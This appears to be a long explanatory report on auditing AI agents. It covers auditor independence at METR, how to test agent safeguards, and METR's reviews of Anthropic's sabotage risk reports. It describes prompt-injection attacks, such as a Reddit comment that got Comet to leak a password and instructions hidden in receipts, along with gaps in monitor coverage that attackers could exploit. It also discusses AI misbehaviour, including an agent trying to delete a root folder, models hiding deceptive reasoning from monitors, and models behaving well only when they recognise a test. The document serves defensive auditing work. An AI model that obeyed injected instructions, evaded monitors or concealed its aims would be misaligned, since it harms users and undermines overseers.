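Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not, and criticizes the comparison on several grounds.

METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would disqualify people with such ties. An accountant who had lived with or dated someone at the audited company would normally be considered to have a conflict of interest. METR has only about 35 employees, compared with thousands at Anthropic, and Gyges believes few of METR's staff work directly on evaluating models.

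Gyges also disputes METR's financial independence. METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models, which is what those companies sell. This access can be worth a lot of money, as the credits stolen in METR's spring security incident were worth about $600,000. METR's recent funding also includes $10 million from a programme at RAND, a research organisation. Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic, funded that programme. Gyges suspects the donors expected the money to reach METR, but concedes there is no proof.

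The last objection is that Anthropic can ask METR to leave, whereas a bank can't dismiss its government supervisor. Gyges argues that METR's staff know this and that Anthropic could at least have signed a contract giving an auditor enforceable powers beyond publication.

METR says that it is funded by donations and that it uses the companies' free credits for evaluations, research and engineering. It also has a policy of trying to reduce conflicts of interest and disclosing in its reports any that remain. METR has published a finding that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate, which is some evidence that it isn't too friendly to criticise the company. But a few critical reports can't establish what an auditor with no such ties would have found, and a friendship can still influence an audit after it is disclosed.

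The strength of the staffing objection depends on the task. Six people could check whether Anthropic had penalised a model's written reasoning during one training run, but they could not supervise everything the company does. METR has no good answer to the objection that it lacks power, because only a law or an enforceable contract could give it that power. METR can produce valuable evidence about Anthropic, but Amodei overstates its role when he compares it to a bank supervisor.

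Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face hack, worries instead that companies may make few claims precise enough for embedded evaluators to verify. In that case, Cotra thinks outsiders should mainly produce new evidence about risk and publish as much of it as they can. Cotra expects that competitors could then copy safety methods that they have difficulty sharing in private, and that scientists who don't profit from faster development could join the debate about standards. Cotra also expects that readers could judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for a company to rely on a friendly one.

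The last benefit partly answers Gyges, since an evaluator's friendships matter less when critics can examine the evidence and reach a different conclusion. It also makes the terms on redaction the most important part of the contract. Cotra accepts that full openness is impossible, and notes that the Hugging Face investigation published its methods but not its prompts or code. But if a company withholds most of the key evidence, readers again have to trust the evaluator. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko that redactions would be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one". A contract could reduce that problem by listing the permitted reasons for redaction and letting someone outside the company settle disputes.

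### Grading independence

Calling an audit "independent" leaves out most of these differences. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) proposes grading an audit of an agent from 0 to 3 on three measures and taking the lowest as the overall grade.

Principal independence concerns who controls the auditor. A developer that reviews itself scores 0, a second team under the same management scores 1, and a separate organisation that the developer pays scores 2. For the top grade, someone other than the developer must appoint and pay the auditor, and the auditor must have enforceable rights of access.

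Substrate independence concerns whether the auditor and the agent share technology, such as the underlying model, tools or safety filters. It matters when an auditor uses AI to examine AI, because an instruction that deceives the expense agent may also deceive an auditing agent built on the same model. If each misses a fault with probability *p*, and the correlation between their misses is *ρ*, the chance that both miss it is *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*). If each misses 20% of faults, both miss 4% when their errors are independent, 12% when the correlation is 0.5, and 20% when they always fail together. Adding more auditors of the same kind helps little. With a correlation of 0.5, even a thousand such auditors provide less information than two independent ones.

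Evidence independence concerns who could have altered the records. An agent's own account of what it did scores 0. Logs controlled by the agent's provider score 1, because the provider can change them but the agent can't. A score of 2 requires a system that would reveal later tampering, and a score of 3 requires protection against records that were false when they were created.

Transluce's pilot would probably score 2 for principal independence, because Transluce is a separate organisation but OpenAI approves its staff and decides what access it gets. Unless OpenAI's transcripts are protected against tampering, the evidence would score only 1, and the whole audit could score no higher. The overall grade would stay the same even if a government paid for and appointed Transluce. Capping the overall grade at the lowest score draws attention to the weakest part of an audit but hides improvements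 in the other parts, so readers need all three scores.

Ghanem and Al-Bander also calculate that a conventional internal audit, with a company team, a second agent and the provider's logs, would reveal only 5.9% of the faults it could in principle see. This figure comes from a mathematical model, not from real audits, so it isn't a measured detection rate. The calculation assumes that 90% of the misses by an auditor from the same model family share a cause with the agent's own misses, and that an internal team has a 60% chance of reporting what it finds.

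Ghanem and Al-Bander emphasise that a high grade doesn't make an audit good, so they want each important record to include a statement of what it covers. For example, a tamper-proof log of an agent's conversations wouldn't record its clicks. The three measures concern control, shared technology and tampering, so readers would still need to know what the auditor was free to publish.

### Too few auditors, and a dispute over whom to trust

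Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs the same range of expertise as the development team. The team can't audit a development job that none of its members understands. Few organisations can assemble such a team, and METR now works with both Anthropic and OpenAI. Illinois will require annual audits of large developers from 2028, which will increase demand for auditors.

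The shortage makes conflicts of interest harder to avoid. The people who best understand how AI companies train their models have often worked for one, and Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reported that an Anthropic employee had recently moved to METR. OpenAI's protocol for embedded assessors provides for conflict disclosures and "cool off periods". A long waiting period would reduce the risk that an assessor is lenient toward a former or future employer, but it would keep qualified people out of an already small field.

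Chiodo expects embedded auditors, who share an office and Friday drinks with a company's staff, to find it harder to criticize the company, and Edwards calls the arrangement a recipe for "cultural capture". But Chiodo insists that auditors need access to people, because having a million documents can be as useless as having none. Rotating team members would preserve that access and leave less time for friendships to form, though each newcomer would have to learn the company's systems.

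The dispute over who should do the work is also political. Curi reported that some White House officials and AI executives considered the existing evaluators too close to the leading companies. Critics also objected to some evaluators' ties to effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good. Many in the movement worry about catastrophic risks from AI. One of the lead investigators of the Hugging Face hack, for example, is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. A METR spokesperson replied that Christiano had joined after the investigation ended. AI companies and safety officials say the research community has always been small and close-knit.

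The alternatives also have conflicts of interest. Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese laboratories review each other's models, which would let competitors see one another's secrets and give them a reason to find fault. Large contractors such as Booz Allen already evaluate AI for clients and have more staff, but they also want those clients' business. Henry Papadatos, who directs SaferAI, told Curi that the companies' voluntary efforts were good but depended on their goodwill. A public body could choose the auditors and collect the fees from the whole industry, so the company being audited would control neither. That body would still have to recruit from the same small group of experts, and the government in power might prefer auditors who shared its politics.

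### Testing without permission

All of these arrangements require the developer's consent, and most companies in the AI Agent Index did not answer a request to check their entries. An outsider can still learn a good deal with an ordinary account. A researcher could open an account with the expense agent, upload invented receipts with hidden instructions and see whether the agent follows them. In August 2025, researchers at Brave, which makes a competing browser, used a similar method to show that instructions in a Reddit comment could make the agent in Perplexity's Comet browser read a one-time password from the user's email and post it publicly.

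The safest tests use only the researcher's own accounts, data and web pages. This is harder with agents than with chatbots, because agents act on other people's systems. A test in which the agent sends a false claim to a real employer or floods a real website with requests could harm someone who never agreed to take part. Researchers often can't test enterprise agents at all, since suppliers may sell them only to businesses. A customer could test its own copy, but its contract might forbid testing or publishing the results.

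Terms of service deter even careful tests. OpenAI's terms of use, for example, have forbidden users to bypass its protective measures or safety mitigations, which a test of those measures has to attempt. A company can respond by closing the researcher's account. Midjourney banned the artist Reid Southen after Southen published evidence that its image generator reproduced scenes from films. Losing an account can end a study halfway through, and a researcher who depends on the company's models for other work may decide not to start one.

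The legal risk in the United States is smaller than it was, but it remains uncertain. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits accessing a computer without authorisation or beyond what is authorised. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people do not break this law merely by using information for a forbidden purpose if they are allowed to access it. The Court did not decide whether a contract alone can put part of a system off limits. In 2022 the Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. That policy does not stop a company from suing, and research into whether an agent misleads its users may not count as security research.

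In 2024, Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed two protections for researchers who test a company's AI systems in good faith and follow its rules for disclosing flaws. Under a legal safe harbour, the company would promise not to sue them. Under a technical safe harbour, it would also promise not to suspend their accounts. Because an attacker could pose as a researcher, Longpre and colleagues suggested that independent bodies such as universities could vet applicants. This would also prevent companies from admitting only researchers they liked.

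Many developers in the AI Agent Index already have a bug bounty or another way to report flaws. But a company writes the rules of its own bounty and can exclude the behaviour that an auditor most wants to test, or require silence until it agrees to publication. A law could instead protect anyone who uses their own accounts, avoids other people's data, stops when a test begins to cause harm and gives the developer a fixed time to repair the flaw before publishing. Without a fixed time, an uncooperative developer could delay publication indefinitely by never replying.

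## Testing the technical safeguards of an agent

Once an auditor has access, through a contract or an ordinary account, the most direct way to check a safeguard is to try to make it fail. The auditor must first decide exactly what to test, because the same product can be safe in one configuration and unsafe in another.

### Test what customers receive

An agent connected to a company's sales database and a web search tool can leak a sales figure by typing it into a search, which a model in a chat window cannot do. The model and each tool may pass when tested separately, because the danger comes from combining them. In *The Perils of Agency* (Lee, He and colleagues, 2026), one developer said that their agent never uses such a pair of tools together.

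Lee and colleagues interviewed 35 developers from different product teams at IBM who had all worked on agent risks. In hour-long sessions, each developer picked a risk their team had tried to reduce, then mapped its causes, its consequences and the controls for each. The developers were candid, but they all worked for one company, described their own work and were probably more aware of risks than most. The counts below show how many developers raised a point in their interview, so a low count doesn't mean the others lacked the control.

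Staufer and colleagues warn that buyers and regulators who see only a model's test results may be falsely reassured about the agent built on it.

An agent's safeguards also depend on its settings. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, when the company's coding agent Codex runs on a user's own computer, by default it has no network access and can change files only in the active workspace. But users can tell it never to ask for approval, and the "danger-full-access" setting removes the limits on files and the network. A claim about Codex that is true under the default settings could therefore be false under these.

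Many people never change default settings, so a safeguard they have to find and turn on protects few of them. Anthropic tells users of its Chrome extension to switch to "Manually approve" if they want to review every action, which implies that users who keep the default may not review them all.

An auditor should test both the default settings and the most permissive ones customers can choose, and ask the company how many sessions use each. If an attack succeeds 1% of the time by default and 20% of the time with full access, and a tenth of sessions have full access, the average success rate is 2.9%. More than two thirds of the successful attacks would come from the sessions with full access.

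### Seven safeguards and how to check them

The table applies the main checks to the expense agent from earlier sections.

| Safeguard | Question | Evidence | Practical test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on tools and permissions | Can the agent do more than its task requires? | Permission code and the actual rights of the agent's account | Use the agent's credentials, without the model, to request another employee's claim |
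| Isolation | What can the agent reach if it misbehaves? | Sandbox settings for every place the agent runs | Make it try to read a planted file and send the contents to the auditor's server |
| Human approval | Does each risky step wait for an informed decision? | Approval code and records of users' decisions | Submit claims by every available route and compare each prompt with the resulting action |
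| Stopping | What still happens after someone presses stop? | Logs of interrupted tasks | Stop a batch of 20 claims after the fifth and count later submissions |
| Records and monitoring | Would anyone notice a harmful action and be able to reconstruct it? | Action logs, alerts and response times | Plant harmful actions and count the alerts |
| Resistance to prompt injection | How often do hidden instructions succeed? | Test plans, attack logs and the version tested | Attack through everything the agent reads, and adapt after each failure |
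| Identification | Can websites and people tell that an AI agent is acting, and whose it is? | Web requests and outgoing messages | Send the agent to the auditor's own website and to a volunteer's inbox |

### Permissions and isolation

A developer can write "never open other employees' claims" in an agent's instructions and call this access control. One developer in the study by Lee and colleagues admitted that an agent can violate such rules, so "the constraints [to the agent] are not really constraints". Another said their company's cybersecurity team had flagged an agent for trying to find and delete a computer's root folder, which contains everything else on the machine.

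The auditor can distinguish a real limit from an instruction to the model by bypassing the model. For the expense agent, the auditor would use the agent's credentials to request another employee's claim directly from the expense system. If the system rejects the request, the limit exists outside the model. If it returns the claim, only the model's behaviour was protecting that employee, even if the model had refused every such request in conversation.

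Official guidance in Singapore and China recommends giving an agent only the access it needs for its task, a principle called least privilege. Google goes further and argues that an agent's permissions should change as its task changes. The expense agent needs to read receipts and prepare claims, but it doesn't need access to the rest of the employee's mailbox.

Some developers give an agent the same permissions as its user. This stops the agent from reading files that the user can't open, but it can also give the agent more rights than its task requires. For example, if a finance director can approve payments, the director's expense agent can approve them too. The auditor should therefore compare the agent's rights with its task as well as with the user's rights.

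"Runs in a sandbox" can also describe very different arrangements. In OpenAI's cloud, Codex runs in a container that can't reach the user's computer. It can download software during setup but then works offline by default. The system removes any passwords or keys configured for the environment before the agent starts. On a user's computer, the operating system enforces the limits, and the user can relax them. An auditor who tested only the cloud version could say little about the local one.

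To test isolation, the auditor can plant a harmless file outside the workspace, instruct the agent to read it, and separately instruct the agent to contact a server that the auditor controls. Anthropic's engineers argue that a sandbox needs to restrict both file and network access, because an agent with only one restriction could use the unrestricted kind of access to get around it. The auditor should also test the routes that the sandbox permits, since an agent that can't open unknown websites may still be able to email the file to a stranger.

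A sandbox also doesn't protect the accounts that a user connects to the agent. ChatGPT agent's virtual computer helped protect the user's laptop, but a hijacked agent could still have misused an email account that the user had connected.

### Human approval

Products differ in which actions need the user's approval. Staufer and colleagues found that three coding or command-line agents required confirmation for sensitive operations such as editing files and running commands, while four browser agents required it only for high-risk steps such as logins and payments. Five agents offered a "watch mode", in which the user supervises critical actions as they happen. Singapore's framework for agents recommends requiring approval for high-stakes actions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and anything else the user specifies.

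With a list of such actions, the auditor can try each one by every available route. The expense agent might ask for confirmation before it clicks "submit" on a web page, but not when it sends the same claim through a connected app or as part of a scheduled task. The company could truthfully state on its help page that the agent asks for confirmation, without mentioning the other routes.

The approval prompt also has to give the user enough information to catch the agent's mistakes. If it reads "Submit hotel claim?" and the agent has misread $40 as $400, the user can approve the claim without seeing the error. With the employer's permission, the auditor can introduce errors like this and count how many employees notice. Logs of response times and refusal rates are useful too, but a low refusal rate doesn't prove that people have stopped paying attention. Anthropic has found that experienced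 users auto-approve actions more often but also interrupt the agent more often.

Some companies now let another AI model make part of these decisions. With Auto-review, an optional feature of Codex, a second agent decides whether Codex may act outside its sandbox. OpenAI reported that sessions with Auto-review stop for human approval about 200 times less often, and that the reviewer approves around 99% of the requests it receives.

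An approval rate of 99% could mean that almost all the requests were harmless or that the reviewer was too lenient. At that rate, the reviewer would refuse about 100 of 10,000 requests. If 150 of the 10,000 were harmful and every refusal was correct, it would still have approved a third of the harmful ones. OpenAI says only that Auto-review catches "many" of the actions that people would want to stop. The auditor would need to have people who don't know the reviewer's decisions judge a sample of approved requests, and to plant some requests that the reviewer ought to refuse.

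OpenAI's *Auto-review* acknowledges that the reviewing agent can make mistakes and that it only evaluates actions for which Codex requests permission to cross a boundary. If Codex deletes the wrong file inside its workspace, where it already has permission to make changes, the reviewer may never evaluate the deletion. A customer who reads that a second agent reviews risky actions could easily miss this limit.

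### Stopping a running agent

Staufer and colleagues found a documented way to pause or stop 20 of the 30 agents in the AI Agent Index. But on some enterprise platforms, the only option is to stop every agent or withdraw the whole deployment, which a manager might hesitate to do over one suspicious claim.

A stop button can close the visible task while work continues on a server. In a test with 20 expense claims, the auditor presses stop after the agent submits the fifth, then checks the expense system rather than the agent's screen. One more claim might get through because the agent had already sent it, but ten more would mean the button had failed. The auditor should check again the next day, in case a scheduled task or a second agent has resumed the work.

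The stop control also has to work when the agent is malfunctioning. If the scaffold only adds a message asking the model to stop, the control works only if the model reads and follows that message. Singapore's government recommends running such controls separately from the agent, where the agent can't tamper with them. To test the stop control, the auditor can set up an agent that ignores every message and check whether the control still ends its work.

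An agent may still have access to the user's accounts after it stops. Notebookcheck, a technology site, explains that users of ChatGPT Work's cloud browser can't sign the agent out from the website where it signed in and have to delete that site's data in ChatGPT's settings instead. An auditor should therefore check which logins, keys and schedules remain after the agent stops.

Reversing the agent's actions is harder. One developer told Lee and colleagues that their team designed an agent so that "whatever the agent does can be undone", but that developer and one other also noted that agents can't reverse every action. The expense agent can withdraw a draft claim, but it can't take back an email that a stranger has already read. A company that promises an "undo" feature should list the actions that the feature doesn't cover.

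### Activity records and monitoring

The auditor can check an agent's records by comparing them with a separate set made during testing. For example, they could give an expense agent ten tasks, record the screen, save every change in the expense system, and then ask the company to reconstruct each task from its own logs. Any action that appears only in the auditor's record is a gap in the company's logs.

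Staufer and colleagues found that ten of the 30 agents provide detailed records of actions along with the model's visible reasoning. Six others summarise the reasoning but lack detailed records of tool use. For 12 agents, they found no usage monitoring, or only a notice when the user reached a usage limit. The phrase "full activity history" could describe products in either of the first two groups, but perhaps not those in the third.

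Where the company stores the records also matters. Codex keeps transcripts of Auto-review sessions on the user's computer by default. They are easy to inspect there, but an agent with full access to that computer could in principle alter them, so the auditor would want another copy that the agent can't change.

Monitoring is meant to catch harmful actions in time, whereas records help after something has gone wrong. A monitor's success depends on how much activity it covers and what share of the harmful actions in that activity it flags. If it covers 90% of activity and flags 80% of the harmful actions there, it catches 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of them. Out of 100 harmful actions, it misses ten because they fall outside its coverage and another 18 because it doesn't flag them.

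A company could truthfully advertise this monitor as "80% accurate at detecting harmful actions", although it detects only 72% of them overall. That figure assumes that harmful actions are spread evenly across the agent's activity. If half of them occur in the tenth of activity that the monitor doesn't cover, it detects only 40%. An attacker who knew about the gap would try to use it, so the auditor should plant some of the test actions where monitoring looks weakest.

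False alarms can reduce the number of harmful actions that staff stop. If 100 of a million actions are harmful, the same monitor catches 72 of them. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the harmless actions that it sees, staff receive about 9,000 false alarms, and fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. Unless the company can review every alarm, staff will stop fewer than 72 of the harmful actions. An auditor therefore needs to check whether staff respond to the planted actions, as well as whether the monitor flags them.

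In 2026, three-week outside exercises at Anthropic and OpenAI found gaps in how the companies monitored their agents.

### Resistance to prompt injection

In a prompt-injection test, the auditor should count harmful results. An expense agent, for example, fails if it files a false claim, even if it notes that the receipt looks suspicious. The auditor should also test the agent with ordinary receipts, because an agent that rejected every receipt would resist all attacks but be useless.

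If 300 independent attempts all fail, as in the earlier example, the true success rate could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. If the agent later read 10,000 such receipts, a 1% rate would result in about 100 false claims. Lowering that upper limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 attempts, all of them failures.

These figures depend on the attempts being independent. An auditor might take ten basic attacks and write each in 30 different ways, for a total of 300 attempts. If all versions of an attack succeed or fail together, the auditor has effectively made ten attempts, and the result is compatible with a success rate of up to about 26%. Readers can't detect this problem if the report mentions only "300 attacks".

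A fixed list of attacks also becomes easier to pass once developers have used it to train the model or tune its filters. Real attackers change their approach when one fails. OpenAI built an automated attacker for Atlas, its former browser agent, that does the same. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security For ChatGPT Atlas*, the system tries a malicious prompt in a simulation, uses the agent's response to refine its strategy and tries again. OpenAI said this finds weaknesses faster than human testing alone.

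An auditor could use such a tool, but it may miss the same attacks as OpenAI's defences, so people from outside the company should attack the agent too. The auditor also has to test attacks through everything the agent reads. For the expense agent, that includes receipts, emails, web pages, calendar entries and any notes it saves. A company might test only web pages and still report that it tests for prompt injection.

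OpenAI says that it tests ChatGPT Work's cloud browser for prompt injection, phishing and unintended actions, and warns that some risk remains. The warning is honest and useful to customers. To treat the claim about testing as evidence, an auditor would need to know the number and type of attacks, how many succeeded, and which version of the browser OpenAI tested.

### Identification to websites and people

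When an agent looks like an ordinary visitor, a website cannot easily refuse it or work out afterwards who was responsible for a purchase. Staufer and colleagues found that seven of the 30 agents publish stable names and network addresses that websites can check, while six present themselves as ordinary Chrome browsers.

A digital signature is stronger evidence of who sent a web request than a browser's name, which anyone can copy. ChatGPT Agent was the only product in the Index that signed its web requests. OpenAI signs each request with a private key, and the website checks the signature against a public key that OpenAI publishes. An auditor can send the agent to their own website, verify the signature, then alter a signed part of the request and confirm that the check fails.

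The signature shows that a request came from OpenAI's system, but not which user sent the agent or whether that user approved the purchase. It also may not cover every way the product reaches the web. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting* describes signed requests from the cloud browser, but ChatGPT can also use a browser in its desktop app or a Chrome extension. The auditor should test those separately.

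For 21 of the 30 agents, Staufer and colleagues found no documented practice of telling users or third parties by default that they are dealing with AI. Enterprise suppliers generally leave disclosure to their customers. A supplier that offers a disclosure setting may describe its product as transparent, even if the setting is off in most customers' accounts. An auditor can test disclosure by having the agent write to a volunteer and checking whether the message identifies the sender as an AI agent.

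### Three products, and what changed

Staufer and colleagues compare ChatGPT Agent, Comet and Breeze as of 31 December 2025. Of the three, ChatGPT Agent had the most documented safeguards. It had approval steps, a virtual computer, signed web requests and its own system card, which covered tests of jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its rules), hallucinations, cyber abilities and other risks. OpenAI also kept the agent off for large organisations until the workspace owner enabled it.

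An auditor could have started by repeating some of the tests in that system card. Staufer and colleagues point out a problem that those tests might not reveal. Users could ask a simple question or start a consequential action in the same chat window, so they might not realise when they had started an action.

Comet gave users few chances to intervene during a task, and there was much less evidence of its safety. Staufer and colleagues found no safety tests specific to the agent, no third-party testing, and no documented sandbox. Perplexity had published research on reducing prompt injection, but not the method or results of any safety evaluation of Comet. Outside researchers found several weaknesses in 2025, including web addresses that could make the agent extract data from connected services.

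Perplexity and website owners also disagreed about whether its agents should identify themselves. Perplexity published names for its automated visitors, but Cloudflare, which sells tools for blocking bots, reported that the company also used undeclared crawlers with generic names to evade blocks. Amazon objected that Comet did not identify itself as an agent, and sued. Perplexity argued that an assistant fetching a page for a user works "just like a human assistant". That is a reasonable argument about who is responsible for the visit, but it isn't a reason for the assistant not to identify itself.

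An auditor of Comet would have to design most of the tests from scratch. Comet had no published safety evaluation, so customers had little beyond outsiders' reports of failures, which can't show how often it works safely.

HubSpot's Breeze had security certificates, which provide little information about an agent's behaviour. It also had a protective layer around the model, taken from Purple Llama, a set of safety tools published by Meta. Customers choose each agent's tools, user roles and approval settings.

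Staufer and colleagues describe Breeze's focus on a company's internal data as a natural sandbox, because it limits the harm an agent can do outside the company. But the agent can still damage the customer records inside that sandbox, and those records may be what the company most wants to protect. They can also contain text from strangers, such as a message typed into a contact form, where an attacker can hide instructions.

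An auditor may learn little about one of HubSpot's Breeze agents by testing another, because customers configure them differently. The auditor could test HubSpot's templates with the default settings, then with approval switched off, and then examine a sample of the agents customers run. HubSpot would be responsible for weak defaults and customers for switching off good ones, though HubSpot would share some of the blame if its platform made the unsafe choice too easy.

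According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026), business customers' logs in ChatGPT Work, the successor to ChatGPT Agent, cover actions as well as conversations. If the new records are complete, that would close the gap in ChatGPT Agent's logs. OpenAI also added Auto-review for important actions that involve connected tools, and the cloud browser still signs its requests.

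Other changes let the agent do more. In July 2026 the cloud browser couldn't sign in to websites or make payments. By 25 August it could work on some websites after the user had signed in, and might stay signed in for later tasks, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes*. On the same day, OpenAI let Plus and Pro users create tasks that start when a new email arrives in Gmail. The agent still waits for the user before taking actions that need approval, and Notebookcheck reports that users confirm bookings and payments one at a time.

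In July, the cloud browser had no signed-in accounts for a prompt injection attack to misuse. In late August, a stranger's email could start a task, and the browser might already be signed in to the user's accounts. Results from a July prompt injection test wouldn't apply to the August version, and neither would the 2025 system card for ChatGPT Agent. Comet and Breeze may also have changed since December 2025, so an auditor would need to repeat the Index's checks before criticising either product today.

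### Why practice falls behind policy

Of the 35 developers interviewed by Lee and colleagues, 22 cited the engineering work that controls require, including maintenance after release, as a reason for weak safeguards, and nine cited time pressure. The developers tended to prioritize risks that threatened the agent's performance, user adoption or legal compliance, or that conflicted with a client's wishes, and could more easily postpone work on other harms.

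Safeguards can also make an agent less useful. Twelve developers described this trade-off, and one said that "the more you limit these tools, the less valued" the agent becomes. Another team replaced much of its agent's freedom with a predefined workflow. Restricting an agent this way may be a good decision, but it gives customers a reason to remove the limits if they can, so the auditor should find out how many do.

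Some controls have the same weaknesses as the agent. Seventeen developers worried about inconsistent controls, many of which rely on a language model to check another model's work. One called such a checker "another point of failure". Ten had trouble assessing risks, often because they had no reliable examples of correct behaviour or because standard tests didn't resemble their product. An auditor who finds a checking model in the expense agent should therefore test it separately, with claims whose correct answers are known.

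IBM had an AI ethics board and company-wide governance tools at the time, although Lee and colleagues did not assess how well these covered agents. Individual teams still had to decide what to fix and when. One developer criticized using a warning to users as a safeguard: "it's a crappy solution. It's just giving up." A company's policy might list the same warning under "user transparency measures".

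An auditor can ask each team for its list of postponed fixes and compare it with what the company tells customers. The auditor should also ask who is responsible for each control. Fifteen developers described limited responsibility for risks in parts that other teams had built, or for risks that they considered outside their job. In one case, an agent depended on another team's tool, which had a security flaw. Fixing the flaw was "not a priority for" the tool's team, so the agent's developers had to look for a way around it. An auditor who interviewed only the agent's team would hear that the team knew about the flaw and was working on it. The auditor would also need to ask the tool's team why the flaw was still there.

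## Judging the quality of safety reports

An auditor rarely has time to repeat every test, so much of an audit depends on tests that the developer ran and wrote up. A system card mostly gives the results, while a risk report uses them to support a conclusion about danger. Even when every number is accurate, a system card can mislead if a test measured the wrong thing, and a risk report's conclusion may not follow from its results.

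### Reading a result

Suppose the expense agent's system card has one sentence on prompt injection, which might be entirely true: "The agent resisted 98% of attacks, well above our internal bar, and we assess the risk as low."

STREAM, a reporting standard that McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues published in 2025, can help identify what the sentence lacks. They wrote it for tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, with advice from 23 experts, and included a three-page template for developers. Its criteria fall under six headings, which also work for agents with a little adaptation.

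| Heading | What a good report provides | What the card's sentence leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance to the threat | The harm that the test represents | Whether a successful "attack" meant a false claim, a leak or only an odd reply |
| Construction and grading | The number and kind of tests, and how testers scored them | How many attacks there were, and who judged them |
| Bringing out abilities | The exact version and settings, and how hard testers tried | The build, the approval settings, and whether attackers could adapt |
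| Performance | Results with their uncertainty | Any range around 98% |
| Baseline | A comparison with people or another system | The score of the previous build, or of this one without its filter |
| Interpretation | How the results led to the conclusion | The value of the "internal bar" and the date the company set it |

If the company made 50 attempts and one succeeded, a standard 95% interval for the true success rate runs from almost zero to about 11%. The rate per attempt also understates the risk, because an attacker can try again. If each attempt succeeds 2% of the time, independently of the others, an attacker who sends ten receipts has an 18% chance of at least one success, and one who sends fifty has a 64% chance.

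Knowing the baseline could reverse the reader's impression. If the previous build resisted 99.5% of the same attacks, successful attacks have become four times as common. And if the company chose its "internal bar" after seeing the score, clearing that bar is not evidence of safety.

Companies can also revise a threshold they have already published. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists an updated threshold for the automation of AI research among the changes since the previous report. A new threshold may be better, but an auditor should apply both the old and the new one to see whether the conclusion changes.

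When a company claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability, a low test score supports the claim only if the testers tried to get a high one. A model that fails a hacking task once, with basic tools, might succeed with better tools or a hundred attempts.

An auditor can't use STREAM to judge whether a test was any good, because a company could satisfy most of the criteria by describing a weak test perfectly. Auditors need a different method to judge the argument a company bases on its tests, and METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports are the best published examples.

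### The 2025 pilot

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low, though not fully negligible, risk of acting on their own in ways that contribute substantially to a catastrophe. Anthropic wrote the report as practice for obligations it might later have under its safety framework.

The argument rested on three claims: Opus 4 was unreliable at highly complex tasks, especially those that took more than tens of minutes; it couldn't reliably hide its reasoning during complex tasks; and it was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted between conversations. Anthropic applied these claims to nine routes to harm, such as planting a backdoor in code or poisoning the training data of a future model.

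METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) grades each claim separately on whether the information was adequate, whether the reasoning was rigorous, and whether METR agreed. Objections can be minor, significant or critical. A significant objection adds real uncertainty but leaves the main conclusion standing, and a critical one would probably overturn it. METR had no critical objections. The final version of the review lists nine minor and three significant objections, down from 17 minor and six significant in an earlier draft, partly because Anthropic had revised its report in response.

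With separate grades, a reviewer can agree with a conclusion and still mark down the argument for it.

METR read the unredacted report, a draft of Anthropic's own internal review, samples from its tests of the model's behaviour, and the evidence behind an earlier decision that Opus 4 had not crossed a capability threshold. It also sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist", a list of assumptions that METR's judgment would depend on. Anthropic had to state whether it could confirm each one and briefly explain why. The assumptions included these:

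- No training had silently reduced the abilities that the tests were meant to measure.
- The model had no unusual features that METR didn't know about and that would substantially affect its dangerous abilities.
- METR's access was good enough to match the best performance Anthropic had seen internally.
- Training had not penalised the model for writing about deception or similar behaviour in its reasoning.

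METR had used a similar checklist with OpenAI for GPT-5. OpenAI's answers increased METR's confidence that the test results were not misleading, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2025).

Anthropic first indicated that training had put a negligible amount of pressure on the model's written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. Such pressure matters because a model penalised for writing about deception may learn to keep deceiving without writing about it, which makes its reasoning less useful for monitoring. If METR had accepted the completed form, Anthropic's first answer would have stayed in the evidence. Auditors should therefore follow up on the most important answers even when they are reassuring.

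METR also tried to check the other answers by asking to interview employees who had not seen them. Anthropic let METR contact volunteers privately, but by publication METR had interviewed only one, whose account was not substantially different. METR also couldn't directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power its newer models had used. Because of these limits, the process was much less able to detect a lie than an honest mistake.

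Some of METR's objections apply to reports on any agent. Anthropic cited Opus 4's susceptibility to prompt injection as a sign that it couldn't carry out complex plans. METR considered this barely any evidence, because an agent can be both easy to trick and very capable. METR also thought Opus 4 might reliably complete hour-long software tasks with a very expensive scaffold, such as one that compares the results of 1,000 attempts. It called this objection minor because such a scaffold would be impractical and a model that needed one would still be far from dangerous.

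Anthropic and METR disagreed mainly about what the model might do without reasoning about it in writing. Anthropic argued that a model this unreliable couldn't devise a strategy to conceal its motives without leaving traces. METR replied that concealment might not need a strategy, because training could have taught the model not to mention certain aims. The model might also recognise a test without working it out in writing, and behave well for that reason. METR still thought serious danger was unlikely, given experience with earlier models and this model's limited abilities.

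### The reviews of March and May 2026

One of METR's three significant objections in 2025 was based on evaluation awareness, the model's ability to recognise a test. This became the main disagreement when METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6 in March. By then, Anthropic had answered more than two dozen questions and shown METR five passages that it had removed from the public version. When the same weakness comes up in two consecutive reviews, an auditor should expect new evidence on it in the next report and shouldn't accept a longer explanation of the old evidence as a substitute.

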